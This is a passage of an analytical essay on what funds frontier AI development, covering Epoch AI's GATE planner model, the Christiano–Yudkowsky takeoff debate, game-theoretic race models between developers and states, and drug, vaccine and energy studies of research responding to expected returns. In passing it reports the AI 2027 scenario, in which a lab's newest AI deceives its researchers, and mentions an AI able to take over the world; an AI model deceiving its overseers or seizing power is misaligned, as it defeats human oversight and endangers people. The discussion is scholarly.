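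Suppose computation per dollar keeps improving at Cotra's 28 per cent and algorithms improve at Davidson's 31 per cent. If developers can still increase the largest run's share of world computing a hundredfold, the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes about six years. If they can increase that share only tenfold, it takes eight or nine years. Both times are considerably shorter than the 11 years on Cotra's schedule, even before AI starts to speed up its own development.

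In the model, spending on computing can rise to 10 per cent of world output. Davidson reasoned that about 60 per cent of output now goes to wages, and that the world might pay a comparable amount for chips if they come to play the role of human brains. He reduced the figure to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI work will be cheaper than human work.

That reasoning covers what AI work would be worth to buyers, but not what a developer would earn by supplying it. Davidson told a reader who had asked about the report that one of its significant weaknesses was that he had not modelled firms' incentives to invest in research or large training runs. He had assumed that investment would rise after wake-up. He accepted that developers might struggle to capture the value they create, and might be unable to raise money for runs costing much more than about $5 billion even after many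 people had woken up.

In terms of the investment rule, waking up means noticing that S, the invention's value to the world, is enormous. An investor who noticed this could still decline to invest if they expected to capture little of that value. Davidson's wake-up covers both strategic and economic value, so government spending driven by fear of a rival has the same effect in the model as company spending driven by profit. The model therefore can't help determine which motive sustains the spending.

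### Comparing the guesses with capital spending

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew by 69 per cent in 2025 and is forecast to grow by 98 per cent in 2026, which would be a 3.3-fold increase in two years. That is between the two-year growth that Davidson's rates imply for global spending on chips (1.6-fold) and for spending on the largest training run (7-fold).

However, it differs from both of them. Capital expenditure pays for land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and some of it serves ordinary cloud customers. Much of the AI hardware runs finished models for users and is never used in a large training run. A few companies can also expand faster than the world as a whole by outbidding other buyers for chips, which adds nothing to the global total. Davidson was in effect counting chips and ignored increases in their price. If a shortage raises the price of the same chip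 by 30 per cent, capital expenditure rises but his measure doesn't.

So the comparison can't show that either 22 or 97 per cent was right. It suggests that willingness to pay had not become the limit by 2026. One would expect this if wake-up had begun, but ordinary growth in paying customers could have the same effect. If Davidson was roughly right about factories, capital spending can keep growing this fast only while the hyperscalers take chips from other buyers or pay more for each one.

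### GATE's planner

Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to derive AI investment from its future benefits, which Davidson had not done. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. This lets AI do a larger share of the world's tasks and provides more "digital workers" to do them. Output rises, and some of it is reinvested in AI. Tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the others, though less than they would if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions.

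An imaginary planner makes every decision for the whole world. The planner divides output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as factories, and also decides how much computing to use for training new models and how much for running existing ones. Expanding quickly costs extra, and for ordinary capital the extra cost quadruples when the rate of construction doubles. Subject to these limits, the planner maximises the total over all future time of

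e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person at time t, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g is population growth. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When η is 1, a rise from $10,000 to $20,000 a year is worth as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000. A planner with a high η has less reason to save for descendants who will be very rich.

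The planner in this objective counts every benefit to everyone rather than profit, which is equivalent to a capture of 100 per cent in the investment rule. The planner also never has to raise money, because it funds the chips from world output. AI can therefore go without customers for years, as long as it eventually raises consumption by enough.

With these advantages, the planner invests very heavily in AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, reported that investment in computing could exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time, and that most of this would come before AI produced much of value. With the default settings, the planner immediately put 20 per cent of world output into AI, which the team called unrealistic. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the best level of AI investment for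 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project.

Potlogea and Ho attribute the number to the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated labour would be worth a large part of that. If it were worth all of it, bringing full automation forward by one year would be worth $50 trillion, ignoring discounting. The planner would then pay $25 trillion to bring it forward by more than six months. A private investor who expected to keep 2.2 per cent of the benefit, Nordhaus's average for past innovations, would pay at most $550 billion to bring it forward by six months.

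In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, and by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho themselves considered the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says in its documentation that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. It also warns that some results may occur because the software failed to find the best plan, and advises users to check whether a surprising result persists when they change the settings slightly.

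### Spillovers and uncertainty

Epoch AI added two optional features to make the planner behave more like real investors. The first is a "wedge" between the social and private returns to research. With a wedge of 10, the planner chooses as if each dollar spent on research achieved only what ten cents would. The second makes the planner uncertain how far automation can go.

Potlogea and Ho tried a wedge of 10 and found that investment in 2025 hardly changed. When they also had the planner assume a 50 per cent chance that automation would stop at 30 per cent of tasks, investment fell from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, or roughly $16 trillion. They concluded that spillovers can't fully explain why real spending is so much lower.

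I don't think the experiment supports that conclusion. The wedge applies only to hardware and software research. The planner still counts the full benefit of every chip, and buying chips is a large part of the investment. A real cloud company also captures little of the benefit from its chips, because of price competition. A better experiment would reduce the return on all AI investment, including chips, to the few per cent of the benefit that innovators have usually kept.

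The uncertainty feature represents investors' behaviour more realistically. The planner starts with several possible relationships between effective compute and automation and gives each a probability. One reaches full automation, while the others follow the same path for a while and then level off. Whenever the results rule one out, the planner drops it and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 100 per cent.

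In Potlogea and Ho's case, the planner starts with a 50 per cent chance of a ceiling at 30 per cent of tasks and a 50 per cent chance of full automation. While AI is automating the first 30 per cent, the results are the same in either case, so the planner's odds stay even. When AI automates slightly more than 30 per cent, the planner rules out the ceiling, the probability of full automation rises to 100 per cent, and investment rises. If the planner had started with a 25 per cent chance of a ceiling at 30 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of a ceiling at 60 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of full automation, the probability of full automation would rise to 67 per cent once AI passed 30 per cent of tasks and to 100 per cent once it passed 60 per cent.

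An example with invented figures shows how such uncertainty affects a funding decision. Suppose AI is equally likely to stop at 30 per cent of tasks, which would be worth $2 trillion to investors, or to reach all of them, which would be worth $10 trillion. Trying to get just past 30 per cent costs $1 trillion, and automating the remaining tasks costs another $7 trillion. Investors who had to commit all $8 trillion at the start would refuse, since the expected value is only $6 trillion. If they can pay the first $1 trillion and then decide, they should go ahead, because they can stop and make $1 trillion if AI stalls at 30 per cent, or continue and make $2 trillion if it does not.

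Funding in stages can therefore sustain a project that nobody would fund all at once. GATE's planner accounts for this, because each plan allows for what later results will reveal. AI companies can do so only partly, since they sign long computing contracts and start building data centres years before they know what the next models can do.

The same example shows how spending could rationally stop. If there really is a ceiling at 30 per cent, the investors train a larger model, find that it can do no more than the last one, and keep the rest of their money. GATE can't produce this outcome because the true relationship in every run is the one that reaches full automation. Epoch AI set it up this way because it was mainly interested in the economics of a transition to AGI. The planner may doubt that full automation is possible, but it only ever learns that the ceiling is less of a limit than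 it feared.

Real investors also have much less clear evidence than GATE's planner, who sees exactly what share of tasks a given amount of compute can automate and can permanently rule out a possibility after one result. Investors see sales, test scores and slow adoption by customers. If sales disappoint, they may not know whether the technology has reached its limit or companies are still reorganising their work around it. They could abandon a method that was about to succeed, or keep funding one that had stopped improving.

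### What reviewers thought of GATE

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of technology and recommended the paper for publication. He also justified its use of a planner, because competitive firms would make the same choices as the planner if markets were complete enough and research had no spillovers, or inventors were properly paid for them. But AI research has many spillovers, so the planner's choices are a poor guide to what companies will do.

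Golub suggested adding taxes and subsidies on investment to GATE. He pointed out that in a market where one firm takes nearly everything, companies may invest too much in the short run to strengthen their claim to later monopoly profits. This works like a subsidy to research. The model could therefore include the fear of being overtaken as a correction in the opposite direction to the spillover wedge, although its size would be hard to estimate.

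The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raised the same issue in their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Benzell objected that a planner would never train the same AI model twice, whereas competing laboratories duplicate much of each other's training. He proposed dividing the simulation's training figures by five, for five leading laboratories, but thought this might delay progress by only about a year because effective compute grows so fast. Fradkin replied that the computing used to serve customers is not duplicated. He also wondered whether rivalry or laboratories' low capture of the value they create affects investment more, and guessed low capture, which would mean too little spending overall.

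If rivalry and low capture cancelled out, GATE's totals could be about right even though its planner has neither problem, but the model would still be wrong about how spending ends. Firms in a patent race drop out when a rival gets too far ahead, and a company without cash has to stop even if its project is worthwhile. A single planner has no rival and can't run out of money while the world has any output to spare. *GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out competition between laboratories and can't calculate prices, wages or interest rates, which lenders and shareholders partly base their decisions on.

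Benzell also set the compute needed for full automation to 10^41 operations, the most pessimistic value the online version allowed. The default was 10^36, and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used about 10^25. Even then, the simulated world economy was growing at 10 per cent a year by 2030. Benzell thought a useful model should at least allow for the possibility that no takeoff happens. Fradkin found that changing one parameter moved the boom from 2027 to 2028. That parameter controls how gradually automation arrives, and nobody knows its true value.

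Potlogea and Ho saw the same resistance to change as a strength. They had expected bottlenecks to restrain growth much more than the model showed. Even when the model included the spillover wedge, the uncertainty and workers who can't change jobs, the economy grew by 12 per cent a year once AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks. This is evidence that a shortage of human labour need not hold growth down during automation, but it is weak evidence that anyone will pay for the automation, since every version of the model includes a planner willing to fund it and a technology that eventually works.

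Golub's main technical doubt was about how GATE models people and AI working together. The model uses one fixed number for how badly a shortage of one task holds back the others. Golub expected this number to change as AI improves, for example if systems that now do routine work for experienced staff come to supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's qualitative results might be fragile if the number varied over time or between industries. Expected returns would also change, because they depend on how much partial automation is worth before full automation arrives.

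### Why real spending is so much lower

GATE's planner spends 24 per cent of world output on AI, about 120 times what investors actually spent in early 2025. This assumes that 10 per cent of output was 50 times actual spending, which puts actual spending at about 0.2 per cent. With both added features, the planner still spends about 75 times as much as real investors did.

Potlogea and Ho offered several explanations. Developers may capture only a small part of the benefit. Investors may expect regulation to keep AI out of some jobs, or governments to tax away exceptional profits. Automating physical work requires robots, whose cost nobody knows. Investors may also avoid risks they can't estimate, copy one another, or assume that the future will be much like the past. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho could not say which explanation mattered most,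 but still took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI.

Low capture seems to me the most likely main cause. If developers kept only 2.2 per cent of the value, that alone would cut what investors are willing to pay for a given speed-up by a factor of 45, though spending need not fall in exact proportion. Uncertainty and the cost of robots could account for much of the rest. On this reading, most investors in 2025 saw AI's potential value but expected it to go to other people, and a convincing demonstration of what AI could do would not change that expectation. Spending could still rise a long way if developers found ways to keep more of the value or came to fear their rivals more.

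Golub noted that companies ignore both the spillover benefits of AI research and its harms, such as the loss of control over weapons, so it is not obvious that they do too little of it. The planner's objective in GATE includes only consumption, so the danger of the resulting AI systems has no effect on which data centres are built in the model.

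## Competition, gradual progress and sudden takeoff

GATE's planner has no competitors and invests in a technology that eventually works, so the model omits the rivalry real developers face and the risk that they bet on the wrong method. Writers on AI safety have argued since 2008 about whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. Much of the argument is about what investors will notice, and when. A separate literature uses game theory to study races between developers.

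### Christiano's case for early investment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that a technology as valuable as advanced AI would attract heavy investment long before anyone perfected it. Engineers can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still be worth a great deal. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, half that sum spent six months earlier would probably have bought an AI that earned enormous profits in the meantime, so somebody would already have spent it. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that one. Christiano therefore expected a long period of rising revenue and investment, with general AI systems earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive.

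According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano also made a testable prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a four-year doubling, which requires growth of 19 per cent a year, would be extraordinary. Christiano called this a slow takeoff only because it would give the world some years of warning.

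The result of the test depends on how fast AI output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy starts when AI produces as much as people. Four years earlier, AI produced only about 1 per cent as much as people, so its growth nearly doubles total output over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output takes the increase past double. If AI output grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces a third as much as people, and total output has risen by only about half in the previous four years. Christiano's prediction would then fail, even though AI had improved at a steady rate.

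Such a failure has few historical precedents. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

The weak point in Christiano's argument, when applied to funding, is that the half-price AI gets built early only if its backers can keep enough of what it produces. World output could double in four years while developers earned little.

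### Yudkowsky's neglected method

In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that investors mostly back what already works, and that a decisive method may look unpromising until its last component is in place. One team could then spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. The Wright brothers' first aircraft and the first nuclear reactor each cost very little compared with what the world was spending on transport or weapons. Yudkowsky thought a trillion dollars could flow into AI while the project that mattered was working on something slightly different from what that money funded.

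Yudkowsky had a second reason to doubt that weaker systems would earn much first. Some technologies produce almost nothing until they cross a threshold. In a nuclear pile, the chain reaction dies out if each reaction sets off an average of 0.999 others, but keeps growing if each sets off 1.001. Regulation could also hide intermediate progress. Yudkowsky has said, seriously, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs official approval.

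Both men discussed the evolution of humans from apes, which looks like a sudden jump in ability after a modest change in the brain. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for skill at science or technology, so large improvements in those skills were still available. AI companies do select for usefulness, and they would quickly adopt a small change that made their product ten times better. He gave a similar explanation for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs, while DeepMind was a large laboratory with far more money. A jump like that becomes much harder once companies are spending trillions of dollars on the same problem.

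Yudkowsky accepted that some industries, such as chip manufacturing, work this way, but asked why anyone should expect AI to become one of them. Christiano himself gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance, so the two differed more in emphasis than in the odds they gave.

### Horses, cars and the market for research

This depends on how efficient the market for AI research is. In an efficient market, each method is funded according to its promise, and no cheap route to an enormous gain stays unfunded for long. Plenty of money and able investors aren't quite enough to make the market efficient, because a researcher may have good reasons for pursuing an odd idea but be unable to convey them to a funder. This is a version of Arrow's problem that buyers can't judge knowledge before they have it.

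One reader of the debate pointed out that people had spent fortunes for thousands of years on breeding faster horses, because wars and trade depended on them. Cars and aircraft then overtook horses through completely different technology. A forecast of the future of transport based on steady progress in horse-breeding would have been badly wrong.

Christiano agreed that new methods often overtake old ones, but said they usually start out worse. People built many poor cars before they built good ones, and cars replaced horses slowly. He guessed that about a tenth of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement. Another reader answered that the poor cars supported Yudkowsky's view. Because they were poor, they attracted little money, which left a lot of room for rapid improvement once investors switched to them. Even rare upsets can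 matter enormously, because a few inventions have most of the impact.

Christiano is more convincing in this exchange about how long the change takes, because cars needed factories, roads and fuel, and their makers had to find customers and capital for decades. Yudkowsky's side is more convincing about what investors can infer from existing spending, because spending on horses did not indicate when cars would arrive. Similarly, a collapse in funding for large language models would not rule out transformative AI if some cheaper method remained to be discovered. But a method that depended on huge numbers of chips would still need backers after its first success, and by then other companies would have noticed it.

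### A race between developers

Neither man's argument depends on developers fearing each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of developers who do fear each other. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

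Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the width of the range of capabilities. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

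s = μ / (e × n)

so safety falls as enmity rises and as more teams enter, until it reaches zero precautions in the limit. When μ is at least e × n, every team chooses full safety.

The table applies their formulas to a case with maximum enmity and μ = 4, which means the largest possible difference in capability between teams is four times the most a team can gain by abandoning safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
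|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here because a leader who can see a close rival takes just enough risk to stay in front. But if enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 8, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 1.6 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

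The model describes how much danger a team will accept to win, not how much it will spend. Each team's capability is drawn at random, and no team can buy more of it. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, criticises this model for leaving out the incentives behind investment. In its own model, two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development.

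In an example with invented numbers, two countries are in a race where coming first is worth $10 trillion and coming second $2 trillion. A cautious country has a 20 per cent chance of beating an accelerating one. If its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth $2.4 trillion. Acceleration by either country also imposes a risk on both. If that risk costs each country less than $2.4 trillion, each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it costs more, both can stay cautious, but only while they trust each other, because once one accelerates, the other bears the risk anyway and gains $2.4 trillion by accelerating too.

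Abraham and colleagues then let the race run over many rounds and add the income that countries earn from AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared risk costs $1 trillion, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, and both countries commit to fixed strategies. Caution then lasts only if it earns each country at least $156 billion a year more than accelerating alone would. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, that difference must be at least $1.4 trillion. Current income therefore matters less to the decision as AGI seems closer, so disappointing sales should do less to slow a race that the participants think is nearly over.

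### Can a state race defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual assumptions behind a national race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also give states reason not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage therefore has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it finishes. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control the AI, and winning would give the winner's government power that liberal democracy might not survive. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to stop if it could be sure the other would stop too.

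In the RAND model's terms, they claim that the shared risk is larger than the gain from accelerating. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this may not deter deployment once a race is under way. If a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser equally, the harm counts as much against waiting as against deploying first, so it cancels out. Each side then deploys even when it expects a net loss, and a larger catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which this happens. Tan proposes making the developer liable for unsafe deployment or sharing the prize.

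The danger cancels out only if it is the same whether or not a country holds back, which requires its rival to go ahead regardless. The cancellation also depends on Tan's assumption that the second country gets almost nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, a racing state runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and how sure everyone is that superintelligence is possible. When the states are nearly level and fear each other more than the AI, both race. When they fear the AI enough, both pause. In between, they may need to trust each other before both will pause, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. Doubt about whether the technology can work makes a pause more attractive,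 because there may be nothing to win.

The best-known story of a race between states is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. A fictional American laboratory uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. When researchers find signs that the newest AI is deceiving them, the main argument against slowing down is that China is close behind. The scenario has one ending in which the laboratory races on and another in which it slows down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Kokotajlo and colleagues were predicting a race, not endorsing one. Their scenario illustrates how fear could override caution, but it can't show how likely that is because it is fiction.

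A race also needs at least two willing participants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and warns the United States against provoking it. If that is right, some American spending responds to a competitor that has not fully entered the race. Mistaken fear can still sustain spending, but that spending could fall very quickly if better information about the rival emerged.

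Newer models look more closely at what developers can see of their rivals' capabilities. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that two firms race perpetually when the danger is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for both to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between a firm developing a capability internally and deploying it. In its model, only deployment brings profit, creates risk and lets rivals see the capability. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that danger that accumulates over time could create conditions for cooperation.

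These models explain why developers want to hurry much better than they explain where the money comes from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* holds each developer's research share constant, and it describes another 2026 model in which competition redirects a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The countries in the RAND model can't go bankrupt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) claims that fierce competition raises research spending, but it infers this from what developers seem to believe about the stakes. A developer that fears losing but has no cash still has to persuade a lender, who may not care which developer wins.

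### When AI does the research

Automated AI research could weaken that constraint. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an expected sequence in which early systems speed up AI research a little, and autonomous systems near human level could later do the vast majority of it. A laboratory would then need fewer researchers and could get more from each chip. It might use such a system to improve its own models instead of selling it, in which case low revenue would no longer mean slow progress.

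Scott Alexander's figure for recent algorithmic progress is a tripling of efficiency every year. If that continued, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would need a little over eight years to achieve the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute that Davidson guessed takeoff would require. If automated researchers doubled the rate of progress, it would take about four years, and if they made progress five times as fast, less than two.

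This is probably too optimistic. Laboratories achieved the recent rate of progress while rapidly increasing the compute they used for experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would limit automated researchers as it limits people. Jones's work on bottlenecks supports this conclusion. Better chip designs would help only after someone had paid to manufacture the chips.

Laboratories also pay rent every month for most of the chips they already use. Anthropic uses the smaller part of its compute to serve customers, and the revenue from those customers covers the rest. If it stopped selling its models to concentrate on research, it would free that smaller part but have to find money elsewhere for nearly the whole bill. Keeping a model private therefore makes a laboratory more dependent on investors at first. The laboratory becomes less dependent only if internal progress is fast enough to produce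 something much more valuable before the money runs out, or if it belongs to a company with other income, such as Google.

Investors would also find such a laboratory hard to judge. They would see the costs immediately and the improved model only after the deployment delay. The laboratory could show them its results in private, but it would have to trust them not to tell its rivals.

### What each account predicts

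The table compares the accounts. Most entries are inferences from the arguments, since neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky was trying to forecast laboratories' finances.

| | Gradual progress (Christiano) | Neglected method (Yudkowsky) | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue disappoints | Investors cut spending and progress slows | Large projects shrink, but a small one may still succeed | Developers spend on while rivals do and funders allow it |
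| One developer leads by far | Unusual, since others fund the same methods | Expected after a breakthrough | Rivals quit or gamble, and the leader can slow down |
| Rivals agree to limits | Unused profit opportunities strain the agreement | Limits on large projects may miss the one that matters | Spending falls if each can check on the others |
| A cheap new method appears | It starts out weak, and money moves to it over several years | Its inventors may finish before others react | Laggards rejoin and the race tightens |

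The race models differ most when one competitor has a large lead. In patent-race models, a follower with no realistic chance of winning stops spending. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard may race because the leader has paused. The results differ partly because firms in a patent race must spend money to stay in, while the only drawback of racing for the states in Roussel's model is added danger. Quitting seems more likely for companies that have to raise money, while a desperate attempt to catch up is more plausible for a state that sees its survival at stake.

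Automated research changes the first row of the table more than the others. If revenue disappointed after AI had taken over most research, a laboratory that already had chips and cash could keep improving its models for a while under any of the three accounts. If revenue disappointed earlier, investors would have to take the promise of automation on trust, along with the laboratory's other promises.

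Events up to late 2026 fit Christiano's account of investment well. In 2021 he expected chip manufacturing to expand enormously and bid up the price of its inputs before AI transformed the economy. Since then, hyperscalers' capital spending has risen sharply and Anthropic has gained thousands of large business customers. His formal test has not been settled, because AI revenue remains far below the trillions he thought likely before explosive growth, and world output has not come close to doubling in four years.

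How much this counts against Yudkowsky is disputed. Around 2023 Christiano suggested treating a sudden takeoff as equally likely to begin at any order of magnitude of AI revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. If revenue reached $1 billion without a sudden takeoff, that would rule out a third of the range and raise the odds of a gradual takeoff to 1.5 times their starting value. At $100 billion, the odds would be 3 times their starting value. A critic replied that believing in a sudden takeoff implies nothing about how much ordinary AI will earn first, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast tritium decays. That defence is fair, but if any amount of revenue is compatible with the theory, rising revenue can't refute it and investors can't use it to decide anything.

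The origins of the present boom give Yudkowsky some support. When the forum note on AGI funding appeared in 2020, training very large language models was a minor pursuit in the technology industry, and investors had neglected a method that turned out to be extremely valuable. But they then had several years to notice, which is closer to the history of the car than the atomic bomb.

Rivalry's effect on spending is harder to assess because revenue has also been growing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that the company won't slow down unless the others do, as a race model would predict. But a company expecting large profits would also keep spending. MiniMax and Z.ai are more informative cases because both spent many times their revenue in 2025 while trailing the American leaders. That is hard to reconcile with a race in which only the winner profits, though their backers may expect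 second place to be profitable or may still hope to catch up. A serious fall in revenue while several laboratories remained close would be a much better test of whether fear of falling behind can sustain investment on its own.

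## How strongly research has responded to expected returns

If expected profit sustains AI research, the amount of research should rise and fall with the expected payoff. Economists have measured this response in research on drugs, vaccines and energy, and in corporate research generally. They usually report it as an elasticity, the percentage change in research that follows a 1 per cent change in its payoff or cost.

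It is hard to measure how strongly research responds to expected returns, because large markets attract research but research also enlarges markets by improving products. A convincing study therefore needs a case in which expected returns changed for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a baby boom or an oil crisis.

### Ageing populations and new drugs

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American baby boomers to measure changes in the potential market for different drugs. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys to work out how much people of each age spent on each category. Holding those spending patterns fixed, they calculated how changes in the number and income of people in each age group altered each category's potential market between 1970 and 2000. As the boomers aged, the market for young people's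 drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew.

When a drug category's potential market grew by an extra 1 per cent, the number of new non-generic drugs approved rose by about 4 per cent. The increase was similar for drugs with entirely new active ingredients.

The elasticity of 4 measures how new drugs responded to growth in the potential market, and the response to actual sales was probably much smaller. In a second survey, drug use grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in the potential market, so new drugs grew roughly in proportion to use, which implies an elasticity of about 1. This conversion is rough, and the true elasticity is higher if new drugs caused some of the extra use. The main estimate of 4 is also uncertain, because it loses statistical significance when antibiotics are left out.

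Drug companies also seem to have planned ahead. The number of entirely new drugs may have responded more to market size five years later than to current market size, though the difference is uncertain. Because development takes 10 to 15 years, Acemoglu and Linn infer that research responds 10 to 20 years before the market changes. This gives some reason to expect that investors will fund AI long before it is profitable, but few markets are as predictable as these drug markets, which change as people age.

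### A much lower estimate

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found that the elasticity of new drugs to expected revenue was only 0.23. They used drug sales in 14 countries and counted new chemical entities, not new versions of existing drugs. To isolate changes in revenue that the new drugs had not caused, they used population, national income and deaths from the diseases each class of drugs treats.

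Dubois and colleagues estimate that one more new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over its lifetime. They checked this against estimates that a new drug costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop. If production and marketing take half of revenue, a drug needs $1.6 billion to $2 billion in revenue to break even, which is not far below their figure.

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies define the market differently. Dubois and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.23 with Acemoglu and Linn's 4, but the 4 measures the response to potential demand. The comparable figure is about 1, still roughly four times as large. The studies also cover different countries and years, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Profit margins were probably higher in the American market, so a given increase in sales there would have justified more research.

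Both studies compare categories of drugs within the same period, so they mainly show how research moves between diseases. Acemoglu and Linn warn that total research may respond quite differently. When they stopped correcting for changes common to all categories, their estimate fell from about 4 to 0.22, although other influences on drug approvals also changed over those years. Dubois and colleagues kept that correction, so the similarity to their estimate of 0.23 is a coincidence.

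This matters for AI because companies can easily move money between kinds of AI products, but raising total spending on AI means taking money and people from the rest of the economy.

### Vaccines already in reach

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) describes three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. All three policies aimed to get more people vaccinated with existing products, and none was a response to a new discovery.

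Finkelstein compared these diseases with up to 26 others that the policies did not affect. The policies added about 1.2 new clinical trials a year for each disease, to a baseline of about 0.5. For every extra dollar of expected yearly revenue, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research and development (R&D). Vaccine approvals also began to rise after seven years.

But Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, which come earlier in the process. The data on those stages were poorer, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The most likely explanation is that companies took existing candidates into human trials when the market improved, and few started looking for new ideas. Higher AI revenue could similarly speed up the release of better versions of existing models without producing any method still needed for transformative AI.

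More research was not always useful, either. Finkelstein estimates that for most of the six diseases, the extra research only took sales from existing vaccines, although the waste was small.

### Energy prices and patents

Energy prices provide a test with much larger changes in payoff. When fuel becomes expensive, inventions that save or replace it become more valuable. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) summarises an earlier study of how patenting in 11 energy technologies followed American energy prices from the 1970s onwards. Popp measured each technology's share of all successful patent applications, so that changes in patent law affecting every field would not distort the result.

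The long-run elasticity of energy technologies' share of patents with respect to energy prices was 0.354, so if prices doubled and stayed there, that share would eventually rise by about 28 per cent. More than half of the effect came within five years. Patenting in individual technologies could grow much faster, especially from a low base. Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975, a larger increase than any elasticity near 0.354 could explain. Solar research in 1972 was perhaps more like AI research in 2015 than like the drug industry, because few people were working on it and many could join.

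*Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) follows individual inventors as natural gas prices change. It estimates that raising the gas price enough to cover the climate damage from burning gas would increase clean-electricity patents by about a third.

### Making research cheaper

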